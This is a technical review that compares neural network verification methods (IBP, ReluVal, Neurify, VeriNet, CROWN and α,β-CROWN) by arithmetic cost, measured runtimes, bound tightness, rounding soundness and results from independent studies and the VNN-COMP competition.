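CROWN runs a backward pass from every layer after the first. The pass from layer i multiplies i − 2 pairs of n × n matrices, which takes (i − 2)n³ multiplications, and then needs another n²n₀ multiplications to reach the inputs. With the adaptive slope, CROWN runs each pass twice, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds.

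Adding up the layers gives these totals:

| Method | Multiplications | Growth with depth |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2n·n₀ + 2(L − 1)n² | linear |
| ReluVal and Neurify | 4(L − 1)n²n₀ | linear |
| VeriNet | (L − 1)n²n₀ + up to L(L − 1)n³/2 | up to quadratic |
| CROWN | 2(L − 1)n²n₀ + (L − 1)(L − 2)n³ | quadratic |

With parallel lines, CROWN needs only one set of products, which halves its total number of multiplications. VeriNet can also save work because each new error initially affects only its own neuron, so the newest block of the error matrix is diagonal and takes fewer multiplications. With both savings, VeriNet's forward method and CROWN's backward method give the same bounds with the same number of multiplications.

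Whether ReluVal or CROWN needs less computation depends on the number of inputs. On one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, ReluVal needs about 0.3 million multiplications and CROWN about 2.8 million. ReluVal loses this advantage on images, where every expression has hundreds of coefficients.

One digit network in the verification competition's library has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. Meyer's two-hidden-layer network probably has the same shape.

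- IBP uses each of the 268,800 weights twice, which makes 0.54 million multiplications.
- ReluVal and Neurify carry 785 numbers per expression. One product takes 256 · 256 · 785 ≈ 51.4 million multiplications at the second hidden layer and 2.0 million at the output. Four of each make 214 million.
- VeriNet needs one of each, 53.5 million, plus up to 18.1 million for the error matrix, or about 72 million in total.
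- CROWN needs 51.4 million for the pass from the second hidden layer and 2.7 million for the pass from the output. Doing both twice makes 108 million.

By this count, VeriNet should take about a third as long as ReluVal, and CROWN about half as long.

### Meyer's timings on a digit network

Meyer measured very different ratios. The last two columns of this table use the counts above.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Multiplications (millions) | Multiplications per second |
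|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.012 | 0.54 | 45 million |
| VeriNet | 0.012 | 72 | 6 billion |
| CROWN | 0.78 | 108 | 140 million |
| ReluVal | 42 | 214 | 5 million |
| Neurify | 43 | 214 | 5 million |

VeriNet was about 3,500 times as fast as ReluVal and Neurify, although based on the counts it should have been only three times as fast. Meyer notes that using one expression and an error matrix is more efficient than using two expressions, but this explains only the factor of three.

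The rates in the last column suggest that the runtime differences come from the programs instead. On the 1.8 GHz laptop Meyer used, VeriNet's six billion multiplications a second is a little over three per clock tick, which is realistic for a good matrix library on a processor that can multiply several numbers at once. ReluVal averages one multiplication every 350 ticks. A program gets that slow when it handles weights or neurons one by one in an interpreted loop, or spends most of its time on something other than arithmetic. At VeriNet's rate, ReluVal's 214 million multiplications would take about 0.04 seconds.

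The original tools don't have this problem to the same degree. ReluVal is about 3,000 lines of C, and Neurify is about 26,000. Both call OpenBLAS, a highly optimised library for matrix products. Wang and colleagues chose it for Neurify after finding that matrix multiplication largely determined the tool's speed. Meyer's versions are all in Matlab, but programs in the same language can still differ in efficiency. ReluVal and Neurify were therefore very likely slow in this study because of their Matlab versions. Profiling that code would show whether this is correct.

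CROWN's time is suspect for the same reason. It took 65 times as long as VeriNet but needed only one and a half times as many multiplications. Zhang and colleagues state CROWN's formula for one output at a time, so a program that follows it literally makes a separate backward pass for every neuron instead of handling a layer as one matrix. That would slow it down considerably, but we can't tell from the published timings whether this happened.

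The original CROWN code seems to have been faster than Meyer's version. Zhang and colleagues report certifying an image on a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. If the network had four hidden layers of 2,560 neurons, a single set of bounds would take about 130 billion multiplications. That implies at least 2 billion multiplications a second, about 15 times the rate of Meyer's version. The true rate must be higher because the search for a certified radius computes the bounds several times.

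The tie between IBP and VeriNet, by contrast, understates the difference in how much arithmetic they do. VeriNet does over 100 times as many multiplications as IBP on this network. At VeriNet's rate, IBP's arithmetic would take about a tenth of a millisecond, so IBP must have spent nearly all of its 0.012 seconds on other things, such as calling functions and moving weights through memory. On a much larger network, the arithmetic would outgrow this fixed overhead, and IBP would be faster than VeriNet.

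### Times per neuron on random networks

For the random networks, Meyer divided each running time by the number of neurons before averaging, as with the output widths. Otherwise the largest networks would have dominated the average. The preprint gives these times in microseconds per neuron:

| Activation function | IBP | VeriNet | ReluVal | Neurify | CROWN | Mixed monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
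| ReLU | 5 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 262 | 849 |
| TanH | 7 | 14 | – | – | 270 | 624 |
| ELU | 6 | 13 | – | – | 258 | 901 |
| SiLU | 7 | – | – | – | – | 941 |

On a ReLU network of 100 neurons, IBP takes roughly 0.5 milliseconds, ReluVal and Neurify 1.4 milliseconds, CROWN 26 milliseconds and mixed monotonicity 85 milliseconds. VeriNet runs slightly faster than IBP, but the method itself can't explain this because it requires more operations, and runtimes on networks this small mostly reflect overhead.

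Curved activation functions take longer to process because the program has to find the lines that bound them. Switching from ReLU to TanH adds 10 microseconds per neuron for VeriNet and 8 for CROWN. This more than triples VeriNet's time but barely changes CROWN's.

Mixed monotonicity is the slowest because it bounds every run of consecutive layers separately. It also needs two corners of the input box for each output, since different outputs can rise and fall with different inputs. Evaluating all these corners takes about n³L³/3 multiplications, which grows with the cube of the depth. Meyer presents this as the tradeoff for handling any of the activation functions without extra work from the user.

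Dividing runtime by the number of neurons doesn't fully remove the effect of network size. Each neuron in a wider network has more incoming weights, so even IBP needs more time per neuron. CROWN's work per neuron grows with the depth and with the square of the width. Per-neuron times from small networks therefore can't be used to predict the times on large ones. The published version reports times in microseconds for small networks and in milliseconds for large ones.

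VeriNet's speed advantage over Neurify grows sharply with network size. VeriNet was 3.5 times as fast on the preprint's small networks, but over 1,000 times as fast on the published version's large random ones. This is partly because the programs respond differently to larger matrices. A typical network from the preprint has about five inputs and five layers of 15 neurons. Going from that network to the digit network raises Neurify's multiplications per neuron from about 290 to about 410,000, a factor of 1,400. Its time per neuron rose even more, from 14 microseconds to about 82 milliseconds. VeriNet's multiplications per neuron rose about 260-fold, but its time per neuron rose only from 4 to 23 microseconds.

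VeriNet's runtimes behave like those of fast matrix routines, which have a fixed overhead per call that dominates on a 15 × 15 matrix and becomes negligible on a 256 × 256 one. The Matlab version of Neurify did not benefit from larger matrices in this way, so the gap between it and VeriNet widened with every increase in size.

### IBP and CROWN in the same software

In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff ran a more controlled test of IBP against CROWN. They computed both sets of bounds with auto_LiRPA on the same networks and eight-core processor. They took the fastest of ten runs after a warm-up and excluded network loading time.

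The networks had learned a wavy function of one input, sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x, and the input could vary by 0.05 in each direction. Each network subtracts one subnetwork from another, with 32 neurons per hidden layer in both. Doubling the depth had the following effect:

| Method | Four layers (ms) | Eight layers (ms) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.21 | 2.35 | 1.9 times |
| CROWN | 13.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 times |
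| α-CROWN | 1,070 | 4,330 | 4.0 times |

These increases are close to the factors of two and four expected from linear and quadratic growth. They are weaker evidence that the number of multiplications grows this way, because software overhead does too. IBP visits each layer once, while the number of layer visits in CROWN's repeated passes grows with the square of the depth. A fixed overhead per visit would therefore produce the same pattern even if the arithmetic took no time.

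Fingerhut and colleagues point out that their measurements don't separate the toolbox's overhead from the time spent computing bounds, but the overhead was certainly large. On these networks, IBP does essentially the same arithmetic as two ordinary runs of the network, yet it took 11 times as long at eight layers. CROWN took 23 times as long as IBP at eight layers, and the ratio could be much higher on wide networks, where multiplications take up most of the time.

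The tightness results changed with depth. Each number in the next table is the width of the output bounds divided by the range of outputs that random sampling found, averaged over five training runs.

| Layers | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | CROWN's time compared with IBP's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.07 | 1.001 | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.004 | 6.7 times |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.002 | 11 times |
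| 6 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.002 | 19 times |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.002 | 23 times |

At eight layers IBP was faster and tighter than CROWN, but this result depends on the unusual architecture. All weights in the two subnetworks are zero or positive, so IBP is exact for each subnetwork and loses precision only at the final subtraction. CROWN loses some precision at every neuron whose activation function bends within its input bounds, and these losses build up with depth.

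An ordinary network mixes positive and negative weights in every layer, so IBP loses precision throughout. Fingerhut and colleagues saw a mild form of this in rising subnetworks whose weights could have either sign. IBP's bounds were wider than those from evaluating the two corners, by a factor of 1.49 at two layers and 1.15 at eight.

Even on the architecture that favoured IBP, its bounds were far looser than CROWN's at two and three layers. Running both methods and keeping the tighter lower and upper bounds would have added only about 4% to CROWN's runtime at eight layers. α-CROWN's bounds were nearly exact at every depth, but at eight layers it took about 80 times as long as CROWN.

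### Language and hardware

Two well-written versions of the same method differ far less in runtime than Meyer's programs do. LeCates and Wu compared α-CROWN in Luna, which they wrote in C++, with α-CROWN in auto_LiRPA, which uses Python. Both used 20 tuning steps and ran on either 40 processor cores or one A100 graphics card (GPU). The table gives the average seconds per problem on four of the 11 benchmarks.

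| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Luna, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, CPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 0.47 | 2.27 | 5.10 | 8.38 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 1.41 | 3.94 | 6.19 | 13.06 |
| Image classification (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 8.37 | 5.25 | 9.53 | 11.93 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 44.88 | 13.32 | 136.59 | 25.37 |

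On the CPU, Luna was between 1.1 and 11 times as fast as auto_LiRPA. Much of the difference on small networks seems to be start-up time, since auto_LiRPA averaged at least five seconds on every benchmark, including ones that Luna finished in half a second. The tools are written in different languages, and they also differ in which hidden bounds they recompute and how they tune them.

The GPU slowed both tools down on the two smallest benchmarks and sped them up on the largest. A GPU does thousands of multiplications at once but takes time to start, and a small network requires too few to make up for that. The gain on CIFAR-100 is larger than the table shows, because the CPU averages leave out the half of the problems that auto_LiRPA failed to finish within five minutes, while the GPU averages include all 200. A ranking by runtime can therefore depend on network size and hardware as well as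 on the bounding method.

On very large networks, a verifier can run out of memory before it reaches its time limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split CROWN's work across two GPUs in two ways, one of which divides both the weights and the matrices of the backward pass. This division cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons.

The saving can loosen the bounds. Each GPU lacks part of the information that CROWN needs for the hidden layers, so the program uses IBP for some of those layers instead. The bounds hardly changed on a digit network with two layers of 256 neurons, but they moved outward by up to 792 on one with six layers.

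Vorobyov and Ilyushin's second scheme stores the weights in pieces and reassembles each matrix just before using it. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical, but peak memory falls by only 34% to 39% on wide networks. They measured memory, not speed, so their results are not evidence that either scheme makes CROWN faster.

They also found that the slopes often take up far more memory than the weights when a full verifier splits neurons and tunes slopes for thousands of cases at once. On the six-layer digit network, the slopes occupied about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 megabytes for the weights. The second scheme showed no advantage once both programs processed the same number of cases. An early test had shown a 27-fold advantage because the programs were processing different numbers of cases.

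### Rounding

A fast program may also do less to guarantee that its bounds are correct. Computers round almost every result, and rounding to the nearest available number can push a lower bound up or an upper bound down. ReluVal and Neurify prevent this with outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Luna and other leading tools don't, which leaves a small risk that a bound is wrong.

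Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger of rounding with a neuron whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. If the program keeps only seven decimal places, both bounds become 0. A weight of 1,000 in the next layer should give the interval [0.00001, 0.00002], but the program returns [0, 0], which excludes every value the neuron can produce. Their tests also showed that similar rounding errors caused Reluplex, an earlier verifier, to report some false counterexamples.

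The errors are usually small. ReluVal and Neurify use 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven significant digits. Adding 784 products can produce an error of about 0.005% of the combined size of the terms. Such an error matters when a bound only just proves a property or when later layers magnify it.

Outward rounding adds computation, though none of these studies measured how much. It is also awkward to combine with a fast matrix library. One call to OpenBLAS performs many thousands of additions and rounds each one internally, so rounding the final result outward once is enough only if that step is larger than the combined rounding error.

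Even perfect outward rounding covers only the verifier's own arithmetic. The bounds hold for the network as a mathematical function, but the software that runs the network also rounds its numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, explain that the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which varies between programs and chips. This effect appeared on a small scale in the two-GPU test, where the bounds for the shallowest networks changed by about 0.00000003 even though the split should have made no difference to them.

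Rounding can also break an assumption behind IBP, that an increasing function takes its largest value at the upper end of an interval. Manino and colleagues give the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which always increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. If an interval contained 15 and ended at 15.00000286, an IBP program that used the value at the upper end as its upper bound would return a bound slightly below the value the network's software can produce at x = 15.

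A verifier could avoid the mismatch by analysing the network's actual code at the bit level. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, and they did poorly on anything larger than a single layer.

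## Do the original tools rank the same way in independent tests?

The original tools rank only partly the same way in independent tests. Like Meyer's comparison, these tests show that IBP gives the loosest bounds and that methods in CROWN's family do better than ReluVal. The order of Neurify and VeriNet is unclear, because each solved more problems than the other on one of two image datasets. CROWN's descendants have also outperformed VeriNet by a wide margin, although the bounding steps of CROWN and VeriNet had identical scores on Meyer's ReLU networks.

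Most of these tests run whole verifiers and count the properties that each one proves or refutes within a time limit, so a tighter bound helps only if it leads to an answer sooner. Refinement, the search for counterexamples, hardware and settings also affect the count.

### When a loose, fast bound wins

Suppose a network's largest output is 1 below a safety limit. A verifier can prove the network safe once its upper bound on that output is at most 1 too high. A tight method takes 0.1 seconds per box, and its bound is 0.9 too high on the whole input box, so it needs only one pass.

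A loose method takes 0.001 seconds per box, but its bound is 4 too high. We assume, in line with the convergence result of Wang and colleagues, that this error halves whenever the verifier halves every input's interval, so two rounds reduce it to 1. The box counts in the table include both the final boxes and the larger ones that the verifier had to bound before splitting them.

| Inputs | Final boxes | Boxes bounded in total | Loose method | Tight method |
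|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 31 | 0.03 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 70 years | 0.1 seconds |

The loose method finishes three times as fast with two inputs but is useless with twenty, unless most of its error comes from a few inputs and the verifier splits only those. If only two of the twenty inputs matter, 31 boxes are again enough.

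Each extra level of neuron splits can also double the number of cases. A method that is 100 times as fast can handle six extra levels in the same time, which produce up to 64 times as many cases, but not seven, which produce up to 128 times as many.

This cycle of splitting and bounding is usually called branch and bound. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how α,β-CROWN split problems on five image-classification networks. They list search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems, each of which needs its own bounds. Splitting a neuron made the bound worse in only 0.1% to 3.4% of the steps. A split can worsen the bound because α,β-CROWN tunes its slopes again for each subproblem.

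Ren and colleagues then changed the search so that it splits several neurons at once and skips the subproblems in between. This cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%. So two verifiers with equally tight bounds can differ noticeably in speed because they search differently.

Bounds also contribute little when a property is false. A verifier refutes the property by finding an input that violates it, and a good attack may find one before any splitting starts.

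### The five methods in one Julia library

Liu and colleagues programmed many verification methods in Julia, preferring readable code to fast code. To compare bounding steps, they used two networks, each with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons. One recognised handwritten digits whose pixels could change by up to 0.004, and the other had random weights and a single input that could vary by up to 0.1 in each direction. For every hidden neuron, they divided the width of each method's interval by the exact width, which they computed with mixed-integer programming.

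The usual order, from loosest to tightest bounds, was IBP, ReluVal, Neurify, then ConvDual and Ai2z, which gave identical bounds. ConvDual is Wong and Kolter's method and bounds neurons the same way as Fast-Lin. Ai2z encloses each layer's values in a zonotope, a set described by a centre plus a sum of terms that vary independently. Liu and colleagues were surprised that the two methods' bounds matched and suggested looking for a proof.

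The equivalence between VeriNet and Fast-Lin, which is CROWN with parallel lines, would explain the identical results. VeriNet's expression and error matrix describe a zonotope, with one term for each input and one for each unstable neuron's error. If Ai2z draws the same parallel lines, as the results suggest, then Liu and colleagues were in effect testing VeriNet's bounds when they tested Ai2z. Their ranking comes from only two networks, but it matches the one Meyer found a year later.

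The times for one bounding pass are harder to use.

| Method | Digit network (milliseconds) | Random network (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.097 | 0.018 |
| ConvDual | 1.13 | 0.253 |
| Ai2z | 8.7 | 0.055 |
| ReluVal | 135 | 0.201 |
| Neurify | 64,000 | 24 |

In Liu and colleagues' program, Neurify took 64 seconds on the digit network, 474 times as long as ReluVal, although both methods need roughly 12 million multiplications by the count in the previous section. This version of Neurify therefore did fewer than 200,000 multiplications a second. Liu and colleagues suspect that the way their program passes sets through the network slowed Neurify down. ReluVal and Neurify took almost equal times in Meyer's Matlab versions, so we can't infer much about the original tools from either study's timings.

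Liu and colleagues also ran the whole ReluVal verifier, including refinement, on 150 robustness properties of digit networks, with pixel changes of up to 0.02 or 0.05. It finished none of them within the limit of 2,500 seconds each. The original ReluVal had also stopped proving digit images safe when the allowed pixel change reached 5 on the 0 to 255 scale (about 0.02), so this result is probably due to the method as well as the code.

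In a second result that differs from the original tool's, the Julia version of ReluVal returned "unknown" after 0.02 seconds on a collision-avoidance network. Liu and colleagues had made the property easier by fixing three of the five inputs, and the original ReluVal had already proved the full version. The Julia program must have stopped splitting very early.

On the same property, ConvDual found a proof in 0.0004 seconds, while Fast-Lin had not returned a result after 24 hours. Both tools compute bounds the same way, so the difference must come from the rest of their code.

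### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested original tools, including Neurify, VeriNet and β-CROWN, which adds neuron splitting to CROWN's bounds. They used 79 published image classifiers, 41 for MNIST's handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. For each network, they took 100 images and tested whether changing every pixel by up to 0.012 could change the classification.

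They ran every tool with its default settings, as an ordinary user might, and allowed an hour per problem. Five tools ran on a single processor core with 3 GB of memory, and the other three used a graphics card with 11 GB. The table shows the number of problems each tool solved on ReLU networks without pooling layers, out of 2,500 per dataset.

| Tool | Hardware | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
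| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |

VeriNet solved twice as many digit problems as Neurify, but Neurify solved more photograph problems. The pattern held when König and colleagues added eight other limits on the pixel change, from 0.004 to 0.04. VeriNet then solved 15,800 digit problems to Neurify's 8,206, and 7,674 photograph problems to Neurify's 8,173.

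The two datasets test different abilities. Of the 1,913 digit problems that at least one CPU tool solved, 1,744 were solved by proof. Of the 972 solved photograph problems, 946 were solved by finding a counterexample and only 26 by proof. Neurify's lead on photographs is therefore mainly a lead in finding counterexamples, and is little evidence of the quality of its bounds.

Even that lead seems to come from Neurify running out of memory less often. Neurify and VeriNet each returned errors on 1,400 photograph problems. On the rest, VeriNet ran out of memory 200 times and Neurify 115 times, while VeriNet ran out of time 59 times and Neurify 70 times. VeriNet therefore had 85 more memory failures but 11 fewer timeouts, which accounts for the whole difference of 74 problems. A memory limit above 3 GB might have reversed the order.

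VeriNet's higher published total on digits also doesn't show that it was better than Neurify on the problems both tools could read. Neurify returned errors on 1,000 of the 2,500 digit problems, mostly because it accepts images only as arrays with two or four dimensions, and many networks used three. It solved 871 of the remaining 1,500. VeriNet solved 1,799 problems in total, so it must have solved at least 799 of those 1,500, but it could have solved many more.

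The version of VeriNet matters too. König and colleagues ran all the CPU tools through DNNV, which translates networks and properties into each verifier's own format. They note that DNNV's copy of VeriNet lags behind the standalone tool.

### Tools that solve different problems

König and colleagues measured how well the tools complement each other by counting how many solved problems would be lost if one tool were removed from the group. On the photographs, Neurify accounted for 75% of these losses among the CPU tools and VeriNet for 20%. On the digits, Neurify again had the highest share, 25% compared with VeriNet's 16%, although Neurify had solved fewer than half as many problems as VeriNet.

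Neurify and VeriNet, run side by side for half an hour each, together solved 963 photograph problems, more than either solved alone in a full hour. Neurify therefore solved at least 122 problems that VeriNet missed, and VeriNet solved at least 48 that Neurify missed. On the digit problems, a similar pairing of VeriNet with nnenum raised the total only from 1,799 to 1,817.

A tool can also solve the most problems yet add almost nothing to a group of tools. β-CROWN solved the most digit problems of any GPU tool, but MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved nearly all of them, so β-CROWN's share of the losses from removing each tool rounded to zero.

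The tools ranked differently on networks with curved activation functions. On digits, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 TanH problems and 581 of 600 sigmoid problems, compared with 319 and 306 for β-CROWN. VeriNet's sigmoid total includes 544 proofs, whereas Meyer's version of VeriNet's bounding step had failed on every sigmoid image. On photographs, VeriNet solved none of the 1,200 problems with these functions, while β-CROWN solved 497 with TanH and 538 with sigmoid. Such large gaps suggest that some tools could not process some of the networks at all.

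The GPU tools had much more computing power, so König and colleagues also compared tools at equal cost. At Amazon's rental prices, a GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour as a small CPU machine, so they cut the GPU tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. β-CROWN still solved 2,245 of the digit problems, two fewer than with the full hour, and 1,819 of the photograph problems. König and colleagues call this comparison illustrative because they used prices for machines similar to their own.

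### VeriNet and CROWN in the annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) began in 2020. It introduced standard hardware and file formats the following year, so differences between tools' 2020 running times partly reflect differences in hardware. α,β-CROWN won in both 2021 and 2022, while VeriNet came second in 2021 and third in 2022.

Huan Zhang, the first author of the CROWN paper, leads the α,β-CROWN team. Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* that the team's 2024 victory was its fourth in a row. α,β-CROWN won again in 2025.

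König and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 results problem by problem. Among the GPU tools, β-CROWN was ahead almost everywhere, except on a group of convolutional and residual networks, where VeriNet solved a few problems that β-CROWN missed. They class VeriNet as a GPU tool in this analysis, so the version that did well in the competition was not the single-core version they tested themselves.

König and colleagues found much more complementarity among verifiers than the competition results showed. They attribute the difference to the competition's smaller set of robustness networks, 17 compared with their 79. Settings may matter too, because competitors can adapt their tools to the benchmarks in advance, while an ordinary user has only the defaults.

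The organisers try to make the comparison fair in three ways.

- **Hardware.** Each team chooses one of several Amazon machines of equal cost. In 2025 the choices were 64 processor cores without a graphics card, 32 cores with a newer card, or 8 cores with an older one.
- **Start-up time.** The organisers run each tool on tiny networks and take its shortest time as its start-up time, then adjust the time limits to compensate. In 2025 this ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. Some problems had a limit of only 20 seconds, so NNV would otherwise have lost most of its time before it began.
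- **Weighting.** The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional score, so a benchmark with many problems counts no more than one with few.

Earlier competitions gave a bonus for speed. The 2025 rules dropped it, so a proof found in one second scored the same as one found just before the time limit.

Equal cost does not fully answer the objection to comparing CPU and GPU tools. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, points out that a GPU can work on one problem with massive parallelism, yet the 2021 competition ranked GPU tools directly against CPU-only tools. A user with many problems could instead give each CPU core its own problem.

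### The 2025 results

The table lists the main track of 16 benchmarks, as reported by Kaulen and colleagues.

| Tool | Main way of bounding | Score | Reported as true | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds from CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds from α-CROWN | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | zonotopes | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
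| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | star sets and zonotopes | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | sampling | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

A star set generalises a zonotope by adding linear constraints on its terms. These constraints can make the set tighter, but computing its bounds then requires a linear programming solver.

The top three tools found similar numbers of counterexamples, with a gap of 64 between first and third. The gap was 419 for properties reported as true. The leaders' advantage therefore lies mainly in proofs, where bounds and refinement matter most. Hardware may explain part of this advantage, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT used a graphics card while PyRAT ran on a CPU machine.

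α,β-CROWN's score was already close to the maximum of 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues also scored the results with a small allowance for rounding, since some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. Under that rule α,β-CROWN scored exactly 1,600, which means that no tool beat it on any of the 16 benchmarks.

The competition does not check proofs, so a tool that reports a property as true gets the points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs and cannot prove anything, yet it gave more "true" answers than PyRAT. The organisers counted 55 of SobolBox's answers as wrong, or 437 with the rounding allowance. A competition score is therefore weaker evidence of soundness than a mathematical argument about the bounds.

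The choice of problems also affects what the scores measure. The α,β-CROWN team supplied two of the image benchmarks in the main track and removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. This makes the benchmarks harder, but it also means a single CROWN pass scores no points for proofs on them, however many easier images it could verify. By contrast, five of the 16 benchmarks have at most six inputs, so tools can do well on them by splitting the input box.

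*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same set-up for the 2026 round in Lisbon. The organisers again ran every tool on Amazon's machines, with settings supplied by the tools' developers.

### What α,β-CROWN adds to CROWN

The α and β in α,β-CROWN stand for two additions to CROWN, the tuned slopes of α-CROWN and a way to use the information from a neuron split.

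When a verifier splits a neuron, one of the two cases assumes that the pre-activation z is at least 0. Plain CROWN can then treat the neuron as linear, but it still minimizes over the whole input box, including inputs where z is negative. β-CROWN subtracts βz from the output f, where β is any nonnegative number. Wherever z is at least 0, f − βz is no larger than f, so the minimum of f − βz over the whole box is a sound lower bound on f for this case.

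Suppose x lies between −1 and 2, and both the output and the split neuron's pre-activation equal x. In the case x ≥ 0, plain CROWN gives a lower bound of −1. Subtracting βx with β = 1 gives x − x = 0, which raises the lower bound to 0, the exact value. The tool tunes β and the slopes together by gradient steps, and a graphics card can do this for many cases at once. Neurify and VeriNet instead pass constraints like x ≥ 0 to a linear programming solver.

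The tool also adds linear constraints that cut away impossible combinations of neuron values, and it can call a mixed-integer solver on small networks. In 2025 the team added a step that discards parts of a subproblem that the tool has already shown to be safe, which more than halved the running time on networks that certify the stability of a control system. The competition results therefore reflect a decade of branch-and-bound techniques as well as CROWN's 2018 bounding step.

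### Which methods are still in use

More later tools build directly on CROWN than on any of the other four methods. α,β-CROWN extends it, NeuralSAT uses α-CROWN's bounds, and nnenum has recently added preliminary support for similar bounds. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound, run on graphics cards.

IBP survives as a cheap first step, as in Luna, and as a training method. The competition includes networks trained with it.

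ReluVal, Neurify and VeriNet did not enter in 2025, but other tools still use their ideas. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN split input boxes on small problems, as ReluVal did, and split neurons on larger ones, as Neurify and VeriNet did. PyRAT and CORA propagate zonotopes, the same kind of set that VeriNet's error matrix describes. Shiqi Wang, who led the work on ReluVal and Neurify, is also the first author of the β-CROWN paper.

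ReluVal and Neurify are probably no longer maintained, though missing a competition does not prove that a tool has been abandoned. Both date from 2018, Neurify's input format already caused 1,000 errors in the tests by König and colleagues, and the tools' lead author moved on to β-CROWN. VeriNet was active until at least 2022, but there is less evidence about whether it is still maintained.

### Why the rankings differ

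The results differ most clearly on Neurify's speed. Meyer's version took 43 seconds for one bounding pass on a digit network. König and colleagues found that the original tool was often the fastest on the digit problems it could solve, even though a full verification may take many passes. This supports the view that Meyer's times for Neurify reflect the Matlab program.

DNNV may run a later version of Neurify, which uses error-based propagation. If so, Neurify and VeriNet compute similar bounds and differ mainly in how they split neurons, search for counterexamples and use memory. That would fit the photograph results, where these other features determined the ranking. Meyer, by contrast, tested the two-expression method from the Neurify paper.

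VeriNet and CROWN tied in Meyer's study, probably because both used parallel lines. In later tests by König and colleagues, β-CROWN solved 448 more digit problems than VeriNet. However, β-CROWN used tuned slopes, split constraints and a graphics card, while VeriNet ran an outdated copy of its code on a single core. These results therefore don't show that CROWN's original bounding step is tighter than VeriNet's.

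The two kinds of test agree about ReluVal on networks with many inputs. Its bounds are loose there, and splitting can make up for that only when there are few inputs, such as the five in collision avoidance.
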